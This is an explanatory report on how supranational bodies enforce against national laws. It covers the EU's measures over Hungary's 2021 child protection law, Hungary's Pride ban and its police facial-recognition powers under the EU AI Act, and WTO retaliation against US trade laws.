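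Another, more basic criticism of the ruling is that the treaty already has a procedure for breaches of Article 2, and its drafters gave the decision to heads of government acting unanimously. If the Commission can obtain a finding of breach from judges, it can avoid the political agreement that Article 7 demands. The Court's defenders can reply that the two procedures lead to different results, because a judgment cannot take away a state's vote. That reply is reasonable, but it does not address the vagueness of the "particularly serious" threshold, which leaves a great deal to the judges. A government told that it has offended the EU's identity may fairly ask where the limit was.

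The Article 2 finding made little practical difference here. Hungary already had to change the law because of the other breaches, and the ruling carried no fine because it was a first judgment. Such a finding could matter more against a law that breaches the Article 2 values but no other EU rule.

### The new government and the money

The judgment came nine days after Orbán lost the election, so it could not have influenced the result. Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 141 of the 199 seats on 12 April, more than the two-thirds needed to amend the constitution. Magyar became prime minister on 9 May.

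Tisza had a large enough majority to remove a hostile president, whereas Tusk's coalition in Poland had lacked the votes to overcome one. Wahl describes a constitutional amendment of 13 July that ended the term of President Tamás Sulyok and, through a new age limit, those of four Constitutional Court judges. Parliament elected a new president in August. This power worries people who welcomed the change of government. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee warned in June that democracy could not depend in the long term on the self-restraint of whoever held such a majority.

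On 29 May, Magyar and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, agreed terms for about €10 billion of recovery money and €6.4 billion of cohesion funds. Hungary then had about three months to complete reforms that had been outstanding for years. It had to carry out its recovery plan by the end of August or lose the support, according to Brussels Signal's *Brussels unblocks €16.4 billion for Hungary after Magyar agrees reforms* (2026).

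In July the EU cleared Hungary's new €10 billion recovery plan, €3.5 billion of it in loans (Eunews, 2026). At the end of August the Hungarian government said it had met every condition, but the Commission disagreed about one. *EU Commission partially clears Hungary's €10bn recovery fund payment* (Euronews, 20 November 2026) cites sources who expected the resulting deduction to be "minimal".

The older suspension was lifted just as quickly. On 9 September Hungary notified the Commission that it had dealt with the problems behind the 2022 decision. The Commission proposed lifting the measures two weeks later, and the Council agreed on 13 October. This restored €4.2 billion and access to the two university programmes, although Hungarian participation might not resume until spring 2027. Xinhua's *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds* (2026) reports the government as saying it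 had amended more than 100 pieces of legislation in recent months.

A further €2.2 billion of cohesion money depended on academic freedom. In May von der Leyen had asked for the gradual closure of the public interest trusts and for new rules on conflicts of interest (The Brussels Times, *Hungary's €10b EU funding hinges on rule-of-law pledges and reforms*, 2026).

John Morijn and Kim Lane Scheppele, whose article Wahl summarises, argued that the Commission had released Poland's money too soon after the 2023 election and was repeating the mistake with Hungary. They wanted it to pay Hungary only once new laws were in force and officials were applying them. The legal adviser Gábor Spuller argued that the Commission should check whether institutions were becoming independent again, not only whether violations had stopped. In July the Commission still found few prosecutions and final judgments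 in high-level corruption cases.

The recovery fund's deadline was the end of August, so waiting for proof could have cost a cooperative government money that the EU had withheld because of its predecessor.

### Repeal, and the argument over closing the case

The 2021 law remained in place through the new government's first months. Ellerton (2026) noted in *Hungarian Parliament Votes to Repeal the "Homo-Propaganda" Law* that Magyar had avoided LGBTQ rights in the campaign. On 7 September, Genovese (2026) reported in *MEPs on track to end article 7 'nuclear option' against Hungary* that the government had neither repealed the law nor said that it would.

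Five weeks later, on 13 October, parliament voted 139 to 51 to remove the bans on "portrayal" and "promotion". The amended law instead protects under-18s from material that could "seriously impair" their physical, intellectual, emotional or moral development. This is close to the Court's wording for content that states may restrict. Activists welcomed the vote but wanted changes to other Orbán-era laws (Thorpe, 2026, *The Hungarian parliament scraps Orbán's anti-LGBTQ measures*).

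The repeal removed one obstacle to ending the Article 7 case. Magyar had said in June that he and Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, agreed the case should end by autumn, according to bne IntelliNews' *Hungary nears exit from Article 7 procedure after Magyar-Metsola talks* (2026). The Council discussed it that month without closing it. Tineke Strik, the Dutch Green who leads Parliament's work on the case, told Genovese that withdrawing the 2021 law was on her checklist. She expected a report in early 2027, after a mission to Hungary planned for late October.

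Parliament opened the case, and withdrawing it takes a two-thirds majority, or 480 of its 719 members. The centre-right European People's Party (EPP), to which Tisza belongs, has 184 seats. The EPP Group's *End Article 7 proceedings against Hungary* argued that the country no longer breaches EU values. Three groups further to the right, with almost 200 seats in total, were likely to support withdrawal because they had never accepted the procedure as legitimate. The four groups together would still be almost 100 votes short, so they need the Socialists and the liberal Renew group.

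Sandro Gozi of Renew wanted real changes before any vote, so that ending the case would not look purely political. By early December the Socialists were demanding further democratic reforms. Euronews' *Socialists put brakes on Hungary's bid to end EU rule-of-law scrutiny* (2026) reports that the question had also become linked to talks over Parliament's mid-term reshuffle. The case, which the Council had left undecided for eight years, may therefore outlast the government that caused it by a year or more.

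### How much the money explains

The election explains most of the change on the 2021 law. Orbán kept the law for almost five years, and extended its restrictions, while the EU withheld money partly because of it. He made concessions on other matters, reforming the judiciary in 2023 and trying to satisfy the Commission on the trusts in 2024. The EU could therefore get changes from his government by freezing funds, but he valued the 2021 law more than the money he might have gained by repealing it.

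The election alone does not explain the timing of the repeal. The new government had not clearly committed to it by June and had still announced nothing in early September. By then the government faced an adverse judgment and a possible fine if it ignored the ruling. In May, von der Leyen had asked for further steps on the law, and the repeal was also a test for ending the Article 7 case. Parliament voted on the same day that the Council restored the €4.2 billion, but probably not in exchange for the money, because the Commission's conditions for that sum concerned corruption and the protection of EU funds.

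Magyar and Orbán's Fidesz party both attributed the repeal to the EU. Hürriyet Daily News' *Hungary cuts anti-LGBT legislation* (2026) reports that Magyar says it would bring Hungary into line with EU rules, while Fidesz accuses the government of "neutering" the law under EU pressure. Each had a reason to say so, because a court judgment let Magyar present a change he had avoided discussing as a legal duty, and Fidesz could portray him as obeying Brussels. EU pressure was less effective on border policy, which the same government was still defending despite the daily asylum fine.

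Money had a clearer effect on the anti-corruption reforms. Tisza had campaigned against corruption and would probably have passed some of the reforms anyway, but the August deadline gave it a strong reason to finish quickly. The freeze may also have helped Magyar win, because he had promised voters that he would bring the EU money home. The number of votes this gained him is unknown, and Hungarians had other reasons to want a new government after sixteen years.

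## Hungary's facial recognition law and the EU AI Act

In March 2025 the Hungarian parliament passed a law that banned Pride marches and let the police use facial recognition to identify participants. The EU's AI Act had begun to restrict police use of that technology six weeks earlier. Rights groups argue that the Hungarian law authorised what the Act forbids, which would make it an early case of legislated noncompliance with binding AI rules. The European Commission said legality depended on how soon after filming the police identified people, and it does not appear to have opened a case under the Act. The government that replaced Viktor Orbán's in 2026 allowed that year's march, but the police probably still have the power to use facial recognition in this way.

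### A law passed in a day

Orbán's parliamentary majority began by proposing a constitutional amendment on 11 March to support a Pride ban, according to the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union (HCLU, 2025). Parliament adopted it in April. Michigan Public's *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to ban LGBTQ+ public events* (2025) reports that the amendment places children's rights to moral, physical and spiritual development above every other right except the right to life. Children's rights to development therefore rank above the right to peaceful assembly.

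The ordinary legislation took much less time. The bill reached parliament on 17 March and passed the next day without consultation, as Amnesty International (2025) recorded. The vote was 136 to 27, according to the American broadcaster KVIA, and some opposition members let off smoke flares in the chamber. The law took effect on 15 April and changed three acts:

- The Assembly Act now banned gatherings that breached the 2021 law's prohibition on depicting or promoting homosexuality to minors.
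- The Infraction Act made it a petty offence to organise or attend such a gathering, with fines of up to 200,000 forints (about €500). It also let the authorities use facial recognition in any petty-offence case where they did not know the offender's identity.
- The act on the state's register of facial images opened that system to all such cases.

Until then, the police could use facial recognition for a petty offence only if it carried a custodial sentence. The new power also covered offences unrelated to children or Pride, such as jaywalking. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025) called it disproportionate because it applied regardless of how serious the offence was. Organising a banned march could also be a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison.

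### From a police image to five matches

The fullest account of the system is *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary violate the prohibition of real-time remote*, a legal analysis by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups. The Hungarian Institute for Forensic Sciences runs the register, using photographs from identity cards, passports and driving licences, as well as some criminal and asylum records. It converts each face into a biometric template, a set of measurements that software can compare, then deletes the photograph and keeps the template with a code linking it to the original record. Since most adults hold at least one of these documents, the register covers far more people than a police file of known offenders would.

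In the standard procedure, the police send the institute an image and its experts search the register. The experts report a match only if two of them reach the same conclusion independently. Petty offences and police identity checks go through a faster procedure, called automatic comparison:

1. The police connect directly to the institute's system and submit a still image.
2. The system converts the face into a template and compares it with the register.
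3. It returns the codes for the five closest matches.
4. The police decide which match may be the suspect.
5. They use the codes to request photographs from the government databases.

The weaker check therefore applies to the lesser offences. A list of five candidates normally includes people who had nothing to do with the offence, and the faster procedure does not require two experts to agree before the police receive a result.

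### What Article 5 prohibits

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies in every member state without a national law to implement it. Article 5, which has applied since 2 February 2025, lists the practices the Act bans. Under Article 5(1)(h), nobody may use "real-time" remote biometric identification, which includes live facial recognition, for "law enforcement" in places open to the public.

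The ban has three exceptions, which let police use facial recognition to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A state that wants to use these exceptions must pass a law with detailed safeguards, and a court or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. Attending a banned march fits none of the exceptions, and neither does organising one, which carries a maximum sentence of one year. The dispute is therefore about whether the ban covers the Hungarian system, which depends on the meaning of "real-time" and "law enforcement".

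The Act defines identification as real-time when the police capture, compare and identify a face "without a significant delay". Short delays still count as real-time, so that nobody can avoid the ban by pausing briefly. The Commission's guidelines add that a delay is significant at least when the person has probably left the place where the police recorded them. Photographing a marcher and identifying her before the crowd disperses is therefore probably real-time use, but submitting the same photograph the next morning is not.

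EDRi bases its argument about real-time use on the procedure as a whole. Police routinely film demonstrations, can apparently open a petty-offence case on the spot, and can query the register directly. The statute does not require them to wait until the march is over. The analysis acknowledges that parts of this account are assumptions, which its authors tried to confirm with a freedom of information request to the police. It shows that the law leaves room for real-time identification, but not that the police have carried it out.

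A government lawyer could reply that the system handles still images one at a time, and that a law that doesn't mention timing can be applied lawfully. That would be a respectable defence under general international law, but EU law is stricter. In 1974 the Court of Justice ruled against France over a nationality quota for ships' crews, although the French government said its officials did not apply the quota to citizens of other member states, because keeping it in law left those sailors unsure of their rights. But the French code openly contradicted EU law, while the Hungarian statute only fails to rule out a forbidden use. The Commission would have had to persuade the Court that this omission was itself a breach.

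The critics have a stronger argument on "law enforcement". The Act defines the term in terms of criminal offences, which Hungarian law separates from petty offences. But the Court decides for itself what counts as criminal, and it considers the nature of the offence and the penalty as well as the national label. In 2021 it treated traffic offences as criminal for data protection purposes although Latvian law classed them as administrative. The definition EDRi quotes from Hungary's own data protection law lists petty-offence cases and criminal procedure separately, so EDRi goes too far in saying that the law treats the first as the second. But the definition places both under "law enforcement", which makes it awkward for Hungary to deny that the police are enforcing the law when they fine a marcher.

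The critics also point out that organising a banned march is a crime, and that cameras looking for the organisers would also record everyone else. If petty offences fell outside the AI Act's ban, people suspected of the most trivial conduct would have the least protection from it. Even if the government had established that petty offences fall outside the ban, it might not have gained much, because police work that is not criminal law enforcement falls under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has its own restrictions on biometric identification.

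Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who helped steer the AI Act through it, thought the Hungarian plan broke both sets of rules. Zsiros quotes him in *Hungary's Gay Pride surveillance would breach the EU's AI Act* as saying that "What was announced by Orbán is illegal". Tamás Lattmann, a Hungarian specialist in EU law, agreed that the plan violated the Act. Zsiros asked the Hungarian government for comment but reported no reply. The government publicly defended the law as a way to protect children, which does not answer either question about Article 5.

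A Commission spokesperson told Zsiros that legality would depend on whether the police used the software in real time or after the event. The Act classifies identification after the event as "high-risk", so the police may do it if they meet requirements such as assessing the effect on fundamental rights. But the Act as adopted applied most of its high-risk rules only from August 2026, and it gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring systems already in service into compliance. Police who identified marchers after the event in 2025 would therefore have faced almost no restriction under the AI Act, though other data protection law still applied.

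### Who could have acted

The Act leaves most enforcement to authorities that each member state designates. For police use of biometrics, the designated authority must be the data protection authority or another body that meets the same standards of independence. Through its AI Office, the Commission has direct powers over developers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, but not over a national police force that searches a face database. To act against Hungary, the Commission would have had to use the ordinary infringement procedure.

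A Hungarian regulator could in principle have told the police to stop using facial recognition, but it would have had to rule that a power parliament had just granted was unlawful, while the government that sponsored the law was still in office. ECNL's *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary* describes helping Hungarian groups prepare submissions to the country's data protection authority, but does not report any decision against the police.

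Under the AI Act, a company that engages in a banned practice can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But Article 99 lets each member state decide how far such fines apply to its own public bodies, so a parliament that authorises its police to break the Act can also exempt them from the fines. Even without an exemption, a fine would mostly move money between public accounts in the same country, and the government could reimburse the police.

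Pressure on suppliers would not have closed this gap, although Benifei said that companies selling facial recognition in Europe had to respect the Act or risk losing their licence to do so. Article 5(1)(h) bans only the use of these systems, while most other prohibitions in Article 5 also cover the sale of the systems they apply to. Under this rule it is the police force that breaks the law, and in Hungary a state institute already ran the database.

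The timetable also made enforcement harder. The rules on fines and the duty to designate national authorities applied only from 2 August 2025, five weeks after the Budapest march but two months before the next banned march, in the southern city of Pécs.

Courts could act from the start, because Article 5 is clear enough for a person to rely on it before a national judge. A Hungarian court could have refused to apply the domestic facial recognition law, or asked the Court of Justice to interpret Article 5. Such a case needs a claimant who knows or can show that the police searched for their face, and a marcher who isn't fined may never find out.

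The litigation that did take place was about the ban on marches. The *Hungary Assembly Act Timeline* from ILGA-Europe, a federation of LGBTI groups, shows how quickly the police could undo a court victory. Hungary's supreme court, the Kúria, overturned three bans on a march planned by four rights groups, each time because the police lacked evidence. The third ruling came on 27 June 2025, and the police banned the march again the next day, when it was due to take place. The Kúria had upheld another ban on 20 June, agreeing that discussing transgender issues breached the new provision.

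In March 2026, criminal courts in Budapest and Pécs suspended the prosecutions of the organisers of the two cities' marches and asked Hungary's Constitutional Court whether parts of the assembly and child protection laws violated EU and international law. Neither case was a challenge to facial recognition.

### The Budapest and Pécs marches

Budapest Pride went ahead on 28 June 2025 without police permission. The city's mayor, Gergely Karácsony, had made it a municipal event and argued that the Assembly Act did not apply. ILGA-Europe estimated the crowd at about 300,000, and the organisers' estimate was higher. The threat of identification did not prevent a large turnout, though it may have kept some people away. About 10,000 more people marched in Pécs on 4 October.

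People saw facial recognition vans at both marches, according to ECNL. The sightings suggest that the police were ready to use the technology, but they do not establish whether or when the police compared anyone's face with the register. The known prosecutions were of organisers, whom the police could identify without a camera. Prosecutors charged Karácsony in January 2026 and Géza Buzás-Hábel, who organised the Pécs march, in February. They proposed fining both men without a trial.

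Rights groups had pressed the Commission to intervene before either march. More than 40 organisations signed an open letter asking it to investigate a possible breach of the AI Act. Four days before the Pécs march, ECNL and two other groups asked for an infringement procedure, an expedited hearing and interim measures (ECNL, *Civil society urges the European Commission to uphold the AI Act*, 2025). The Commission took none of these steps in time. After the 2026 change of government, ECNL wrote that the use of facial recognition "remains unchallenged".

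The Commission had some reason for caution. It did not know how the police were using the system, and if it lost the first case under Article 5 on weak evidence, the judgment could narrow the ban for every member state. Its existing case against the 2021 law was also close to a decision and could undermine the legal basis for banning the marches. On 5 June, three weeks before Budapest Pride, the Advocate General advising the Court had sided with the Commission on every ground.

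That does not explain why the Commission failed to open an infringement procedure. A letter of formal notice requires only a suspicion, and EDRi had already listed what the Commission's AI Office needed to find out, including how quickly the police could connect to the register. ILGA-Europe's *Infringement ruling tests whether Magyar will Put pro-EU commitments into practice* notes that sixteen member states had joined the case against the 2021 law, so political isolation was not an obstacle either.

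An ordinary lawsuit would have been too slow to block Hungary's law before the Budapest march. The Hungarian parliament passed the law 102 days before the march. In the dispute over Polish judges, the Court's interim order came 104 days after the Commission sued, not counting the time taken by the two stages before the lawsuit. The Court can move much faster once it has a case. In 2017, a week after the Commission asked, it provisionally ordered Poland to stop logging in the Białowieża Forest.

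In 2025, the Commission had a case before the Court over the 2021 law. It could have asked for interim measures in that case, on the grounds that Hungary was now using the contested law to ban marches. An order suspending the 2021 provisions would have weakened the ban on Pride, but the police could still have used facial recognition for every other petty offence, because that power does not depend on the 2021 law.

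### After the change of government

In 2026 the police applied the same assembly law in opposite ways within three months. On 11 March, while Orbán was still in power, they banned a silent, stationary demonstration for the International Transgender Day of Visibility. On 29 May, less than three weeks after Péter Magyar became prime minister, they announced that Budapest Pride could go ahead. The Washington Blade reports that they restricted three counter-demonstrations instead.

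Parliament had not changed the law behind the 2025 ban, and it was still in force on the day of the march, according to *A rendőrség feltehetőleg a kormányváltás miatt nem tiltotta meg a Budapest Pride-ot* (Czene, 2026). In the same article, Szabolcs Hegyi, a legal expert at the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union, suspected that Orbán had ordered the 2025 ban and that the police did not issue another because the government had changed. Nine days before the march, rights groups had asked the government and parliament to withdraw the law, warning that the authorities could still use it to harass marchers, according to *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (HVG, 2026).

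By then the Court of Justice had ruled against the 2021 law. The ruling undermined the ban on Pride, which used that law's definition of forbidden content, but the case did not address whether Hungary's use of facial recognition complied with the AI Act. Hungary could therefore comply with the judgment without giving up facial recognition.

Hungary's new child protection law probably leaves the police's facial recognition powers in place. The package that parliament passed on 13 October 2026 amended six laws, according to Vajdaság MA's *Elfogadta a magyar parlament az új gyermekvédelmi törvényt* (2026). The report describes new rules on media content and advertising and on infants left in hospitals, but does not mention facial recognition. Removing the prohibition on "portrayal" and "promotion" takes away the main ground for banning a Pride march. It does not by itself change the clause in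 the Infraction Act that lets the police use facial recognition to identify anyone they suspect of a petty offence. That clause remains in force unless one of the six amendments repealed it.

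## United States trade laws and WTO retaliation

A government that objects to another World Trade Organization member's trade law must bring the case itself, because the WTO has no equivalent of the European Commission to take members to court. If the government wins and the law stays in force, it can usually obtain only authorised retaliation, which is permission to raise trade barriers of its own. Other members have often used this system against US laws, with mixed results. Congress repealed the Byrd Amendment, the US government paid Brazil to end a case over cotton subsidies, and Antigua and Barbuda never obtained compliance on online gambling. Since December 2019, a losing member has also been able to halt a case by appealing, because the WTO's appeals court has no judges to hear it.

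### From complaint to retaliation

The WTO's Dispute Settlement Understanding sets out the steps:

1. The complaining member requests consultations, and the two governments have 60 days to settle.
2. If they fail, a panel of experts decides whether the law breaks WTO rules.
3. Either side can appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, a standing court with seven seats.
4. The Dispute Settlement Body, on which every member sits, adopts the ruling. It can refuse only if all members agree to, including the winner.
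5. The loser gets a "reasonable period of time" to comply. If the two sides cannot agree on its length, an arbitrator sets it.
6. If the loser misses the deadline, the two sides can negotiate compensation, such as lower tariffs on other goods. A second panel can decide whether the loser has complied, if they disagree about that.
7. Without a deal, the winner can ask to retaliate. The loser can send the proposed amount to arbitration, after which the Dispute Settlement Body gives its authorisation.

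A WTO ruling should take about a year from the creation of the panel, including an appeal, according to the Austrian chamber of commerce's flow chart *Ablauf des WTO-Streitbeilegungsverfahrens*. The Byrd Amendment case took 25 months from the request for consultations to the adoption of the ruling, and the US then had eleven months to comply.

Under Article 22.4, the winner may retaliate only to an extent "equivalent" to the harm it suffers from the breach. The arbitrators in the gambling dispute accepted that retaliation is meant to "induce compliance", but held that this purpose does not justify going beyond the equivalent amount, so they could not add a penalty for defiance (WTO, *United States*, 2007).

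A government that loses a WTO dispute owes nothing for past harm, because the WTO's rules displace the general duty in international law to make full reparation. Arbitrators normally measure the harm as it stands when the compliance period ends, and retaliation covers only the harm that continues after that. A government can therefore pass a law that breaks WTO rules, defend it through a panel and an appeal, use up its time to comply and then repeal it without paying anything.

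### The Byrd Amendment

When a foreign company sells goods in the US below their normal price, a practice called dumping, the US can charge an anti-dumping duty on top of the ordinary tariff. It can charge a similar duty to offset a foreign subsidy. The Treasury normally keeps the money, but the Continued Dumping and Subsidy Offset Act, known as the Byrd Amendment, gave it to American producers of the competing goods.

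Congress attached the law to an agricultural spending bill, which the president signed on 28 October 2000. Nine WTO members requested consultations that December, and Canada and Mexico joined them the following May, according to *Continued Dumping and Subsidy Offset Act of 2000*, a case summary from the Office of the US Trade Representative. In January 2003 the Dispute Settlement Body adopted a ruling that WTO agreements do not permit this response to dumping or subsidies. The US missed its 27 December deadline to comply, and eight of the eleven complainants asked to retaliate.

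According to the WTO's *United States* (2004), the arbitrators' decision on Japan's request, Japan argued that every payment was itself a violation, so the complainants should be able to retaliate for the whole sum. The US argued that the harm might be zero, because the payments were worth less than 1% of most recipients' sales and firms could spend the money on anything they liked.

The arbitrators rejected both positions. A breach and the harm it causes are separate things, they reasoned, so they had to estimate how much trade the payments displaced. They used a simple model:

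Lost imports = payments × pass-through × elasticity of substitution × import ratio

Pass-through is the share of the payment that a firm uses to cut its prices. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily buyers switch from imports to the cheaper American product. The import ratio compares the value of imports with that of domestic sales in the same markets. The product of these three terms is a coefficient that ranged from 0.22 to 1.49 depending on the year and the assumptions, and the arbitrators settled on 0.72.

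If the US paid out $50 million in a year from duties on Japanese goods, Japan could therefore put extra tariffs on $36 million of American exports. This limit applies to the value of the exports, not to the tariff revenue. The arbitrators suggested a 100% duty as a relatively transparent way to stay within the limit.

Each complainant could base its retaliation only on payments linked to its own exports. Payments from duties on the goods of countries that had not complained were just as unlawful, but nobody could retaliate over them. The arbitrators noted this gap.

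The arbitrators' most useful decision was to set the amount of retaliation each year by a formula, so that it rose and fell with the US payments and would reach zero if they stopped. Earlier awards had mostly set one permanent figure. Under a fixed figure, the US could have doubled its payments without facing more retaliation, and halving them would not have reduced it.

Congress repealed the Byrd Amendment in February 2006, just over five years after passing it and three years after the ruling. But the repeal still allowed payments from duties on goods imported before October 2007, and some of those duties took years to settle. The EU and Japan were still retaliating over the payments in March 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service's *WTO Dispute Settlement* (2011). Congress had limited the remaining funds only three months earlier. The formula handled this partial repeal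 well because the right to retaliate shrank with the payments, and no one had to decide whether the US had complied.

Retaliation probably contributed to the repeal, but so did the budget. Congress repealed the law in a deficit-reduction bill, and keeping the duties in the Treasury saved money. The sums at stake for each complainant were also small compared with American exports, though the arbitrators had cautioned that very large retaliation might fail in one case and a limited amount might succeed in another.

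### Brazil's cotton case

Brazil complained to the WTO in 2002 about US subsidies to cotton farmers and about government guarantees for loans to foreign buyers of American crops. It won before a panel in 2004 and again on appeal. The budget act that repealed the Byrd Amendment also ended one of the cotton programmes, but Congress kept others that the ruling covered.

In December 2009 Brazil announced that it could retaliate against $829.3 million of US trade in 2010. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Brazil’s WTO Case Against the U.S. Cotton Program*, Brazil drew up a preliminary list of 222 American products, worth $561 million, on which it might charge duties of up to 100%. It would use the remaining $268.3 million for cross-retaliation, which means suspending obligations in a different area from the one where the breach occurred. Its main targets were American copyrights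 and patents.

Tariffs hurt the country that imposes them, because its own firms and consumers pay more for imports. Suspending a patent can benefit that country, since local companies may then make the product without paying for a licence. Suspending patents and copyrights also gives American drug makers and film studios, which gain nothing from cotton subsidies, a strong reason to lobby against a law that puts their income at risk.

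The US negotiated before Brazil carried out the plan. Under a 2010 agreement, it paid $147 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton growers, and Brazil held off. The payments were to continue until Congress changed the subsidies and loan guarantees, according to IATP, an American research group on farm and trade policy. The payments stopped in October 2013 because of US budget cuts, according to *U.S., Brazil Cotton Agreement Protects Trade*, from the Office of Rep. Crawford. Brazil then revived its threat.

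Congress passed a new farm bill in early 2014. The bill cut direct payments to cotton farmers but added several layers of insurance support, according to Agri-Pulse's *U.S., Brazil reach agreement ending decade-old cotton dispute*. Brazil asked for a WTO panel to check whether the new programmes complied. The two governments settled that October, before any panel ruled.

USTR's *United States and Brazil Reach Agreement to End WTO Cotton Dispute* (2014) reports that the US made a final payment of $300 million and accepted new limits on its export loan guarantees, and that Brazil gave up its right to retaliate. The Congressional Research Service adds that Brazil promised not to challenge US cotton support while the 2014 farm bill was in force. IATP calculates that $147 million of the $300 million was money the US already owed for the year in which it had stopped paying, so the settlement itself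 cost $153 million.

The threat of retaliation therefore produced money and tighter rules on export guarantees, but did much less to end domestic subsidies. After twelve years, Brazil ended the case by agreeing not to challenge the legality of the programs that replaced them.

### Antigua and online gambling

Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country with fewer than 100,000 people, built an industry that took online bets from Americans. In 2003 it challenged three US federal laws that prohibited such betting, arguing that the US had promised under the General Agreement on Trade in Services to open its market.

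The Appellate Body agreed in 2005 that the US had made that promise. It also accepted that the three laws were necessary to protect public morals or maintain public order, which would normally have excused them. The US lost on the narrower point that a fourth law, on horse racing, appeared to let American companies take remote bets that foreign companies could not. Congress could have complied by amending the horse-racing law so that the same rules applied to American and foreign companies.

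The United States did not comply with the WTO ruling by the deadline of April 2006, and a second panel confirmed this in May 2007. Antigua then asked to impose $3.443 billion a year in retaliation, while the US put the harm at $500,000. In December the arbitrators awarded $21 million, about 0.6% of Antigua's claim.

The figures differed so much because they assumed different forms of compliance. Antigua compared its actual sales with what it would have sold if the US had opened its entire online gambling market. A majority of the arbitrators assumed that the US would have opened only betting on horse races, since that was the point on which it had lost. *The WTO Gambling Dispute*, from the American Society of International Law, explains that the US went further. It argued that horse racing made up 7% of the gambling market, which reduced Antigua's possible exports to $3.3 million, and then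 cut that figure again because Antigua had lost customers to competitors in other countries.

A small country also has trouble using an award. Antigua imported few American services and would mostly have harmed itself by restricting them, so the arbitrators let it suspend American intellectual property rights instead. The US objected that Antigua had not explained how it would keep the suspension within the award's limit. The concern was reasonable because unlicensed films are hard to value once people start copying them.

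In January 2013, the Dispute Settlement Body gave Antigua final authorisation to retaliate against the US by suspending intellectual property protection. Antigua said at the time that it had never received a settlement proposal from the US and that the Americans had "simply failed to respond or do anything", according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Antigua To Retaliate Against US By Suspending IP Rights Protection* (2013). Seventeen months later, Antigua had still not used the right, as Intellectual Property Watch's *Bark But No Bite* (2014) reports, and American critics of the award were portraying the country as a pirate nation.

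The US also began negotiating to withdraw its gambling commitment, which would have changed the treaty to fit US law. USTR's *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services* still lists the dispute as pending, more than twenty years after it began.

Brazil and Antigua both targeted American intellectual property, so the choice of target alone does not explain why only Brazil was paid. Brazil could threaten companies that earned large sums in its market, and it could also impose tariffs on hundreds of millions of dollars of goods. Antigua's retaliation would have cost all American copyright holders together $21 million a year, which gave none of them much reason to press Congress to change gambling law.

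### Paying to keep the law

Good Authority's *Why the deal to pay Brazil $300 million* argues that the US bought its way out of the cotton dispute twice, first with the yearly payments and then with the lump sum. Other cotton exporters, including poor countries in West Africa, had suffered from the same subsidies but got nothing from either deal.

Some scholars have considered this kind of outcome a legitimate use of the system. In 1996 the trade lawyer Judith Bello argued that WTO rules leave a losing member free to choose between complying, offering compensation and accepting retaliation. The law professors Warren Schwartz and Alan Sykes made the economic case in 2002. Suppose a law is worth $500 million to the country that passes it and costs its trading partners $200 million. If the country keeps the law and makes up the $200 million, everyone is at least as well off as if it had repealed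 the law. Economists call this an efficient breach. A rule that limits retaliation to the harm done generally allows efficient breaches and discourages others, whereas a heavier penalty would force the repeal of laws worth keeping.

In practice, retaliation costs the violator too little. The violator faces no retaliation for the years before its deadline to comply, and none from countries that did not sue. Retaliation also seldom compensates the people the law harmed. A Brazilian tariff on American goods, for example, gives no money to Brazilian cotton farmers. The argument also assumes that money can make up for the damage, which is plausible for lost sales but much less so for a law that endangers people in other countries.

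John Jackson, a leading trade law scholar, replied to Bello on legal grounds in 1997. He pointed out that the Dispute Settlement Understanding makes compensation and retaliation temporary and gives full compliance priority over both. Another provision exempts members from having to withdraw measures that harm other members but break no rule. That exemption would be pointless if members were equally free to keep measures that do break the rules.

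Jackson was right about the law, and the continuing duty to comply has some practical value. When the US stopped paying Brazil in 2013, Brazil could threaten retaliation again because the subsidies still violated WTO rules. If the payments had bought the US a right to keep the subsidies, Brazil could only have claimed the unpaid money.

A government can leave an obligation unmet for many years. In 2011 the Congressional Research Service listed an unresolved dispute with Japan over a provision of US anti-dumping law. The US was still presenting status reports on it in November 2026, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). Mainly large economies can choose to pay instead of complying. Antigua could not have afforded to keep a law that cost the US billions of dollars a year, nor could it have ignored American tariffs.

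### Appeals into the void

The Appellate Body needs three members to hear a case. The Dispute Settlement Body appoints them by consensus, so one government can block an appointment. The US has blocked every appointment since 2017. As members' terms ended, their number fell below three in December 2019, and the Appellate Body could no longer decide appeals.

According to a report from METI, Japan's trade ministry, the US objected that the Appellate Body overran its 90-day deadline, let its members finish cases after their terms had ended, gave opinions on issues it did not need to decide, reviewed the meaning of WTO members' domestic laws and treated its own reports as precedent. In *WTO Appeals Paralysis Weakens Global Agricultural Trade Enforcement*, St. James connects the American grievance to particular defeats, including the cotton case. The US has a point that governments never expressly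 agreed to a system of precedent, but its remedy also freed every WTO member from enforcement in cases where the law was clear.

An appeal now stops the sequence at its third step. The Dispute Settlement Body cannot adopt a panel's ruling while an appeal is pending, and appeals stay pending indefinitely because the appeals court has no judges. Until the ruling is adopted, the loser has no deadline to comply and the winner cannot request authorised retaliation. Diplomats call this appealing into the void. At the end of 2022, appeals in 25 disputes were pending, according to the WTO's *Annual Report 2023* (2023).

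In April 2020, 47 WTO members notified the organization of a substitute appeal process, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (WTO Plurilaterals, *The MPIA*). Participants agree in advance to send appeals between them to arbitrators, whose decision is binding. In September 2026 the arrangement had 62 participants, covering 60.4% of world trade (The Brussels Times, *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme*, 2026). They include the EU and its member states, China, Japan, Brazil and the UK.

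The US has not joined the arrangement, which applies only when both sides belong to it. Otherwise, the loser can still appeal into the void, as *Appeals after the Appellate Body* explains. The arrangement therefore works between governments that want binding rulings, but a government that plans to keep an unlawful law can stay out. The EU tried to close this gap in 2021 with a regulation that lets it retaliate without WTO authorisation against a member that appeals into the void and refuses arbitration.

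### The Inflation Reduction Act

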